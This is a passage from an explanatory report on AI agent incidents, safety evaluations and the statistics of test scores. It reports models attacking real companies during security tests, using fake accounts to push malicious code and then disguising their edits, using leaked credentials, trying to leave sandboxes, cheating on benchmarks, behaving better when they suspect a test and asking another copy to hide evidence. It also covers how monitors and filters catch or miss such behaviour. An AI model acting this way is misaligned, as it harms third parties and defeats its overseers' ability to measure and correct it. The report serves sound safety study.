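The other two models had different faults. The research model was less one-sided than Mythos 5. During its deliberation, it read 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a fresh copy. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Evidence that the company had existed for years only reduced the share of reruns that went on to interact with the company's system from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was forbidden reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of those reruns only read from the system. A direct instruction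 from the operator reduced it to zero. Considering ownership or permission would have stopped Opus 4.7, but its reasoning raised either one in just 1.5% of reruns.

### A second investigation of Mythos 5

Anthropic ran all of these experiments on its own models. The closest independent check is from a different incident, which AISI found in its tests in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs with the model. These were complete runs from the beginning, so the 21% rate does not depend on a chosen starting point or on made-up replies. With only 43 runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from about 10% to 35%.

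AISI (2026) reports that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour for AISI in simulated copies of the test, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make it clearer that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model did not attack less often.

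Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that the model's actions can be inconsistent with its statements. They found similar but weaker results in other models from more than one company, so biased reasoning is probably not specific to Anthropic's training.

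The two investigations differ on whether telling Mythos 5 the truth makes it stop. Anthropic's unambiguous line stopped the original attack every time, but AISI's edits apparently made no difference. The edits differed in wording and position and came from different incidents, so both results can be right. Still, the difference in results is a reason not to rely on a clear warning to stop the model in a new situation.

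### Repeating the incidents in simulation

Resampling starts in the middle of a run that has already gone wrong, so developers have to start from the beginning to learn how often a model gets into that position. Anthropic built exercises in which one AI model simulates the environment and another tries to complete the task. In the exercise closest to the incidents, the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Graders looked for severely harmful actions, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

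Anthropic reports that, out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82%, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. If each model had 150 runs, chance alone could shift these figures by roughly six to eight percentage points. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other two is therefore far too large to be luck, but chance could easily explain the difference between 31% and 33%.

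The full results fit better with Mythos 5 being unusually bad than with each generation behaving better than the last. Opus 4.7, which caused what Anthropic in July called the most serious impact, took severely harmful actions in 22% of runs, less often than either of the newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%. Anthropic is wary of using the exercise to rank models precisely.

A second exercise tested whether models would try to leave their sandbox. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was the most likely to try, but its chart shows a rate of 59% for Mythos 5 and 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

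The absolute rates are even harder to interpret than the ranking. The model that runs the exercise tries to bring out bad behaviour, which probably makes the rates higher than in a fixed test. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. Anthropic also tried replaying the original transcripts with other models, but those models had to continue from another model's actions, usually for only one turn. The results varied widely. Opus 5 always refused to proceed from the chosen point in Mythos 5's transcript, but almost never refused at the chosen point in the research model's transcript.

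A more basic difficulty is that the re-runs are simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one is right. In the harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated 76% of the time. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people or organisations it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only when they said the environment was simulated. If the simulation contained clues that it wasn't real, such as messages from supposed humans that read like machine text, the models' conclusion was justified and less worrying than the same conclusion in the original incidents.

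Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Their results support this, because a model that gives invalid reasons for thinking its victims are simulated may give the same reasons when the victims are real, as Mythos 5 did. If evaluators discounted every such run, they would exclude the behaviour that caused the incidents.

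Suspicion can also shift the rates in the other direction, because a model that thinks it is being watched may behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sibling, Claude Fable 5.2, also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world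 behaviour harder to predict. The drop from 39% to 3.1% is too large to be chance, but the test alone cannot show how much of it would carry over to real work.

Mythos 5.1's rate on the same test was 21%. In Anthropic's September sandbox exercise, it tried to get out in 0% of runs. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different actions. A reader who saw only the September result would have formed a much better opinion of the model.

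AISI has used simulation to look for this behaviour before a release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the model's filters to see what the model would attempt. It ran these simulations with Petri, a tool that grew out of the system Anthropic uses for its own exercises, so the two organisations' results may share some distortions.

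Resampling and simulation leave a model's weights unchanged, so neither can establish how a disposition arose. To investigate that, Anthropic trained a model similar in size to its Opus models on 80 real environments that had proved open to cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a version of Opus 4.8 trained to cheat in this way attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs. None of the released models that Anthropic tested did so. This is good evidence that rewarded cheating can produce such behaviour. Anthropic did not find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and the milder forms it saw in that model's training did not become more common as training went on.

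### Back-tests are counterfactual claims

A company that says a new safeguard would have prevented an incident is making a claim about something that did not happen. Anthropic makes such claims about its new live monitors and the filters on its released models, and OpenAI makes one about its current monitoring.

These claims are weaker when the safeguard was built after the incident, because its designers knew what the model had done and could adjust the safeguard until it raised the alarm. In an extreme case, a rule that blocks only the address of the company attacked in July would pass the back-test but would not stop attacks on any other company. Anthropic's older filters are better evidence of general protection, because the company had not built them for this kind of failure.

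Even so, blocking all three of the main incidents is limited evidence. A filter that catches 60% of similar attacks would catch all three about one time in five. Anthropic could have made the test harder by setting aside the transcript of its fourth incident, which came to light only in August, until the new safeguards were finished. It tested its filters against the first three. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also claims its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in AISI's incident. That incident became public on 4 August, while Anthropic was building its new monitors, so it may not be a fresh test either.

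Back-tests on past incidents also don't measure false alarms. Anthropic's misuse filters reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (fragments of text) of each transcript, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. They would have blocked the incidents by blocking the tests. The filters also flagged more than 40% of the models' turns when Anthropic scored the actions separately, but the company doesn't use them in security tests because they raise the alarm so often. Their success in the back-test is evidence of how they would respond to a customer who asks Claude to attack someone, but much weaker evidence about how to run a security test safely.

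Once a safeguard blocks an action, the rest of the original transcript no longer shows what the model would have done next. Anthropic therefore resampled the model's actions from the point of the block, though only in a limited number of cases. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and the filter blocked it again. Counting how many of the original actions a filter would have flagged would not show this difference.

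Back-tests can at least produce unwelcome results. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that one of its after-the-fact monitors would have missed one of the incidents. If a company adjusted a safeguard until it passed and published only the final result, readers would not see such failures.

Detection is also only the first step in preventing harm. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, yet a back-test of the tool that raised that alert would have counted it as a success. To support the claim that a monitor would have prevented the July attack, OpenAI would also have to show that an alert now stops the run or reaches someone who will stop it. Anthropic's new monitors block the action and end the task before alerting a person, so its claim depends less on what staff decide at the time.

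### METR's investigation

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR to check the company's account through an independent investigation of all four incidents. The investigation will initially last eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are broader than those of the six-day review at OpenAI, which excluded training and safeguards.

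METR does not appear to have published its findings by mid-November 2026. Eight weeks from the 9 September announcement would have ended in early November, so an extension or a few weeks of writing could explain the wait.

Two other METR publications about Anthropic came out in the meantime and are easy to confuse with this investigation. The first is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assesses part of a company report from August. They worked only from that report and call their review relatively lightweight. They gave Anthropic the right to veto it, but the company removed nothing. The second is a METR report of 5 November on how far AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers that report and notes that it is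 separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

METR could settle several questions Anthropic left open. Anthropic said in July that the planned review would let METR run the models involved. METR could then use its own graders to check the grades behind the 5.5%, and let the research model continue for several hundred actions instead of ten to see whether it usually stops eventually.

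## When a test score reflects luck

Anthropic's 5.5% came from many reruns, but most published test scores come from a single pass through a few hundred questions. Chance alone can move these scores by several percentage points, yet developers use them to choose between model versions, announce progress and help decide whether a release is safe.

### What varies between two runs

A model may answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Another equally suitable set would have been slightly easier or harder for the model. Prompts, tools and grading rules also affect the score. A developer usually keeps these fixed within its own tests, but they differ between developers, so their effects on scores reflect circumstances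 more often than luck.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much programming agents' scores vary when the same test is repeated. The study ran three models, each with two sets of surrounding software and two randomness settings, on the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. It repeated the test ten times for each combination, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst scores among the ten repeats differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies.

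Developers can try to remove random variation in scores by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each fragment of text. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most probable fragment. In one experiment, scores still varied at zero, partly because of rounding and the way servers process many requests together. Lowering the temperature also changed the performance that the test was meant to measure. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the problems at its usual temperature and only 20.4% at zero.

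All three models were weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, whose scores may vary less. In *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in images, the standard deviation between repeats ranged from 0.19 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra to 2.47 for Kimi K3, though each figure is a rough estimate from only three repeats. Runs can diverge more on long tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, describes three runs of one model on one task from an identical starting state. The scores ranged from 0, a total failure, to 0.679, which meant the model had completed much of the work.

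### The standard error of a score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Miller at Anthropic, sets out the formulas that much later work builds on. It treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on the sample and the score it would get on the whole pool. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, its standard error is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

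If a model gets half of 100 questions right, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 40% to 60%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.6 points.

The formula underestimates the standard error when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for the grouping in tests of Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

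Asking each question several times reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller shows that prediction noise makes up two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error). Averaging *K* answers to each question then multiplies the total variance by (1 + 2/*K*)/3. Two answers per question remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds, so the developer needs more questions to reduce it further.

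A developer can compare two models more precisely by giving both the same questions and comparing their answers one by one. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the noise from the choice of questions cancels out. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a test with 164 programming questions. If two models each get about half right, their scores would need to differ by 11 points before a developer comparing the separate scores could rule out chance at the usual standard. Pairing the answers and averaging over repeated attempts lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

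Detecting a small improvement takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation for SWE-bench Verified that puts the number at about 9 runs of the whole test for a 2-point gain and about 36 for a 1-point gain.

### How often reports give the uncertainty

In 2024, Miller described an industry habit of printing the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was an exception, though Miller considered some of its confidence intervals too narrow and others too wide.

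*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that their creators rarely performed statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 16% of the benchmarks in that review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A smaller review, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), examined 28 sets of results from studies of AI in hiring. Of these, 21 gave single figures with no measure of how much they might vary.

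These reviews mostly cover academic work, and the larger one may have missed tests that companies released without peer review. No similar count appears to exist for the reports developers publish with their models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, requires at least a confidence interval or standard error. For full credit, a developer must also state the number of runs.

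An interval can mislead if it omits a source of noise. Wang points out that some researchers repeat a test on the same questions and report the spread between runs as the whole uncertainty. This leaves out data noise, which may be the larger part.

### Three successes in ten, then six

AISI tests whether models can carry out long cyberattacks on simulated networks. Its exercise "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the exercise, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a later checkpoint, a version of the model saved further into its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*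 reports that this checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

The success rate doubled, but ten attempts are few. Fisher's exact test assumes that the checkpoints are equally good and that chance alone divided the nine successes between the two groups of ten. The most even split, four and five, would then happen about 63% of the time. A split at least as uneven as three and six would happen about 37% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.37). Researchers conventionally want *p* below 0.05 before they rule out chance.

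The checkpoints may still differ in skill, even though chance could explain the gap in their scores. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need nearly 50 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be expensive, because each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

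AISI had other evidence of an improvement. The first checkpoint did not complete a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", and the later one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first also had ten attempts, that result alone gives *p* ≈ 0.21, and an exact test that combines both exercises gives about 0.07, which is suggestive but still inconclusive. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, calls the April version "much stronger" than an early internal one, but it refers to AISI's testing, so its opinion is not entirely independent.

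Counting only complete successes also discards information, because a run that stalls at step 31 counts the same as one that stalls at step 2. The first checkpoint completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, completed 16. Comparing how many steps the two Mythos checkpoints completed in each run might settle the question without new attempts.

AISI concludes from the later results that new versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what AI can do. That is plausible, and the first completion of "Cooling Tower" matters whatever the exact success rates are, because it proves that the model can do it. But ten attempts are too few to treat the doubling from three to six as a precise measurement, and the same will be true of the next ten.

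### Picking the best

Chance matters more when someone tests many models and reports the highest score. Suppose ten equally good models would each get 50% right in the long run. Each answers 100 independent questions, so each score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the ten scores averages about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, or about 58%.

| Equal models tested | Average top score, 100 questions | Average top score, 1,000 questions |
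|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 51% |
| 10 | 58% | 52% |
| 100 | 63% | 54% |

The winner is no better than the others. On a test with new questions, its score would fall to 50% on average, and its developer might waste time looking for what had gone wrong. Statisticians call the overestimate in the first score the winner's curse.

When a developer saves ten checkpoints near the end of training and keeps the one with the best score, that score probably overstates the checkpoint's ability, because selecting the highest score also selects for luck. Keeping that checkpoint is still sensible, because if the checkpoints differ at all in ability, the highest scorer is the best guess at the strongest. The developer can get a fairer estimate of its ability by choosing the checkpoint with one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

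Developers can also use the scores of neighbouring checkpoints to estimate how much luck went into a training run, without repeating the run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that the variation among a run's last checkpoints closely tracks the variation between models trained from different random starting points, or on the same data in a different order. Averaging over checkpoints can reveal real differences between models. In an example from Wang, one model's lead over another on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.7 standard errors with a single set of answers to 3.5 after averaging five consecutive checkpoints.

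Selection makes safety results look better in the same way. Suppose that ten versions of a model each misbehave in 10% of situations, and a developer tests each one 100 times and picks the version with the lowest rate. On average, that version's measured rate will be between 5% and 6%. The developer could announce that it had nearly halved the problem, even though the low rate was due to luck and the version still misbehaves in 10% of situations.

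Public rankings select from far more than ten models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a ranking of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, where two models tied for first at 79.2%. They repeatedly ranked the models on random samples of the tasks and measured how much higher the winners scored on each sample than on the full set. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the leaders' score.

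This correction is small, but the records on this test were also small. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Each announcement was weak evidence of progress on its own, though those seven records could still be real, since each new leader had to beat an earlier score that luck had probably raised as well. A rule of thumb from Wang puts the standard error of the difference between two models scoring near 79% on 500 tasks at about 1.8 points, so a lead of less than about 3.5 points could easily be chance.

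The order at the top was also unstable. When Xu and colleagues resampled the tasks, the top two models each came first about 30% of the time, and the third-place model came first 26% of the time. They placed 13 models in a leading group that the test could not separate. To check their correction, they used half the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks to pick a winner and the other half to rescore it. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

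### High scores credited to the wrong skill

Repeating a test reduces sampling error, but if the test measures something other than what its users think, more runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

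| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each interval accounts for chance only under its own scoring rule. The same runs produced both figures, but a reader who saw only the first row would think 71 hours was very unlikely.

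None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with skills it did not use. Counting it as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks without a shortcut. Leaving cheats out avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which were the most informative. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

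ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as OpenAI's own products do.

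| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% is the best of six adapter scores (two settings are not in the table), and the lowest was 96.7%, so luck may explain some of the last few points, but it could hardly explain the 37-point gap between the best scores with each harness.

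ARC Prize treats the standard harness as better for comparing models, and the adapter as a test of what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. Many early reports mixed results from the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. With the same harness for both, Astra's lead falls from 92 points to 55. That is still a very large lead, but more than a third of the reported gap came from the change of harness.

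Some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 to replace a less reliable version, and gave up on it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flaws were tests that reject correct solutions because they require a particular way of writing the code or check for features missing from the problem description.

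That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If nobody could solve them fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real progress.

Some models could also pass the flawed tests because they had seen the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, which added about 6 points to its score. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a setting that the problem did not describe but a later version of the software had introduced. Someone who saw only the score would have credited that success to programming skill.

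OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. Leading models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task had rejected correct work, a model could not have scored above about 70% through correct work alone, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. This happened partly because some tests accepted incomplete fixes. Overly lenient tests raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

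Xu and colleagues' correction for luck does not address these faults, because every sample of the tasks contains the same kinds of flawed problems. A developer has to read individual questions and answers to find these problems. This is easier now that AI models can do much of the reading. In OpenAI's second audit, an automated filter narrowed the 731 tasks to 286, which both AI agents and engineers then examined.

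### Low scores that look reassuring

A low score on a test of a dangerous ability is good news, so the model's developer has less reason to question it. But the score may be low because of weak elicitation, which means the testers didn't give the model suitable instructions, tools or computing time to show what it can do.

OpenAI investigated a low score on an ability it wanted its model to have. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Staff examined the model's attempts and found that the official harness discarded its private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long, so the model had to keep working out each game again. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%,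 while producing a sixth as much output.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in that explanation, since the two settings are features of its own products, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support it. More worryingly, a dangerous-capability test could have a similar fault that nobody looks for. Broken tasks, or a harness that made a model forget its plans, would make the model look less able to attack a network, and that result would fit what the developer hoped to find. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are a developer's arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

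AISI estimates models' time horizon, meaning how long a cyber task they can complete, under deliberately restrictive conditions. It allows only 2.5 million tokens per task and gives the model simple software to work with. AISI writes that this understates what models can do but keeps results comparable over time. Without the token limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt without the limit. The estimates are useful for following a trend, but they are not an upper bound on a model's ability.

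A low score may also come from a different version of the model than the one in use. According to Epoch AI, some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.5, which was roughly true of the early version they had in mind. Anthropic's partners received a stronger version. The first checkpoint also failed "Cooling Tower", which simulates a network that controls industrial equipment. AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. By May, a later checkpoint had finished the exercise.

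Better tools and more computing time can correct weak elicitation, but they help less when a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, recognises 80% of tests, and always behaves well in those. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 2%. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real situations but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.5%. Running ten times as many tests would not correct this figure, but it would make the developer more confident in it.

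There is good evidence that models notice tests, but how much this affects their behaviour is uncertain. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment and showing substantial awareness of its situation. Claude Mythos 5.2 often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. To estimate the effect, evaluators can compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. The comparison is imperfect because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and the situations that make it suspicious may also differ from the rest in other ways.

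Sol's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour were fairly overt, and OpenAI detected incidents inside the company and told METR about them. METR found this somewhat reassuring and takes it as a sign that OpenAI would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR credits OpenAI for monitoring its internal use of models and for not training them to change what they write in their chain of thought, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions.

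The argument holds only if dangerous tendencies are about as visible as ordinary cheating. The incidents that OpenAI shared give some reason to doubt this, because they included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It says that an ordinary test before release cannot show whether a model is safer or just better at hiding misbehaviour, and that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside evaluators promise roughly this kind of access.

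## What near misses and incident-free use show

Most test runs and releases cause no harm that the developer knows about. Sometimes a safeguard worked, sometimes nothing tested the safeguards, and occasionally the developer avoided harm by luck. A developer that counts all of these as successes will become overconfident.

### How people judge a narrow escape

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance helped avert failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure. This is also outcome bias, but here participants gave the manager credit for good luck.

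Further experiments by Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses affect what people do next. In one, everyone read the same information about failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People who knew of near misses tended to choose the riskier option because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. If so, they were accepting more risk without having learned anything that justified it. Taking more risk could be reasonable when a near miss is evidence that failure is less likely. For example, a machine that has survived several storms may be sturdier than its designers thought, so the estimated chance of failure should fall a little.

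The effect can also reverse. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined how people with varying levels of expertise made decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged precautions.

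The wording of an incident report may therefore influence how careful its readers are afterwards. People also have motives for choosing one interpretation over the other. Tetlock (1998) found that experts rejected claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims undermined their preferred explanation of the past. They accepted such claims when doing so could excuse a failed forecast. A developer that has called its test environment secure has a similar motive to conclude that an incident was minor.

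Even a sincere feeling that something almost happened is a poor guide to how likely it was. In *Understanding “almost”*, participants tended to say that an event had almost happened when a small change to its cause would have made it happen. Someone whose lottery ticket is one digit off feels close to winning, but that ticket was no more likely to win than any other.

Results from surveys outside the laboratory are more mixed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, found that those who had recently had a close call generally reported higher perceived risk. A narrow escape from a tractor may be too frightening to mistake for a success. Alternatively, students who worry more about accidents may remember more close calls.

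Many people do not recognise near misses. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, only 33% of the surveyed nurses identified one correctly, and about half said they rarely or never reported them. Leadership may help people recognise near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, which found that the agency recognised near misses more often when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects.

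### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation can come to accept a recurring warning as normal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets.

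Engineers had found damage to O-rings after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed it, decided the seals still had enough margin, and came to expect damage of that kind. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. Literary Hub's *How we prepare for the worst case scenario or fail to* quotes her explanation that deviant behaviour becomes an organisation's norm when people repeat it without catastrophe. In her account, the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed they were being careful.

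The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had attributed the launch decision to culture when she should have attributed it to power. The evening before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the manufacturer's managers then overruled the engineers. If Perrow is right, better standards for inspecting seals would not have been enough, because the engineers also needed the authority to stop the launch.

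The idea is also much easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Every complex programme tolerates some anomalies, and most never cause an accident. To avoid hindsight, a reviewer can ask why the team tolerated the anomaly at the time. A measurement of how much damage a seal can take does not depend on luck. "It held last time" is a much weaker reason, because the team could give it after every flight until the one that failed.

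AISI gives a similar explanation for part of its July incident. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. OpenAI's decision to continue its test after the June alert is a less certain example because the public account doesn't explain the responders' reasoning.

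### Harm that outsiders prevented

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of AISI's 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer to accept malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

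The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected that the agent's code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. In its investigation, AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it writes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

Those two descriptions match the two interpretations that Tinsley and colleagues studied, a disaster that did not occur and one that almost happened. But the case doesn't quite fit their definition of a near miss, which includes only good outcomes that depended on chance and excludes last-minute rescues. A maintainer who reads proposed code carefully is a real safeguard, but AISI was lucky that its agent had approached one, since AISI had neither chosen the maintainer nor checked how the project reviewed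 changes.

The case of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's other malicious package is similar. Anthropic believes they were all isolated scanners run by security vendors. The isolation protected most of the vendors, but one scanner leaked its access credentials during the installation, and Anthropic reports that the model used them to enter that vendor's live database.

Chance probably played a smaller part in who installed the package than a reader might infer from "15 out of 15". Mythos 5 had chosen a package name that nobody had registered, so few real programs would have had reason to request it, while scanners look for new packages regardless of name. A name similar to that of a popular package might have attracted ordinary programmers as well, and Anthropic did not control which name the model chose.

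### How nuclear regulators score near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how close each serious event at a power plant came to damaging the reactor's core. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The year before, an expert committee had recommended that the agency use operating experience more in assessing risk.

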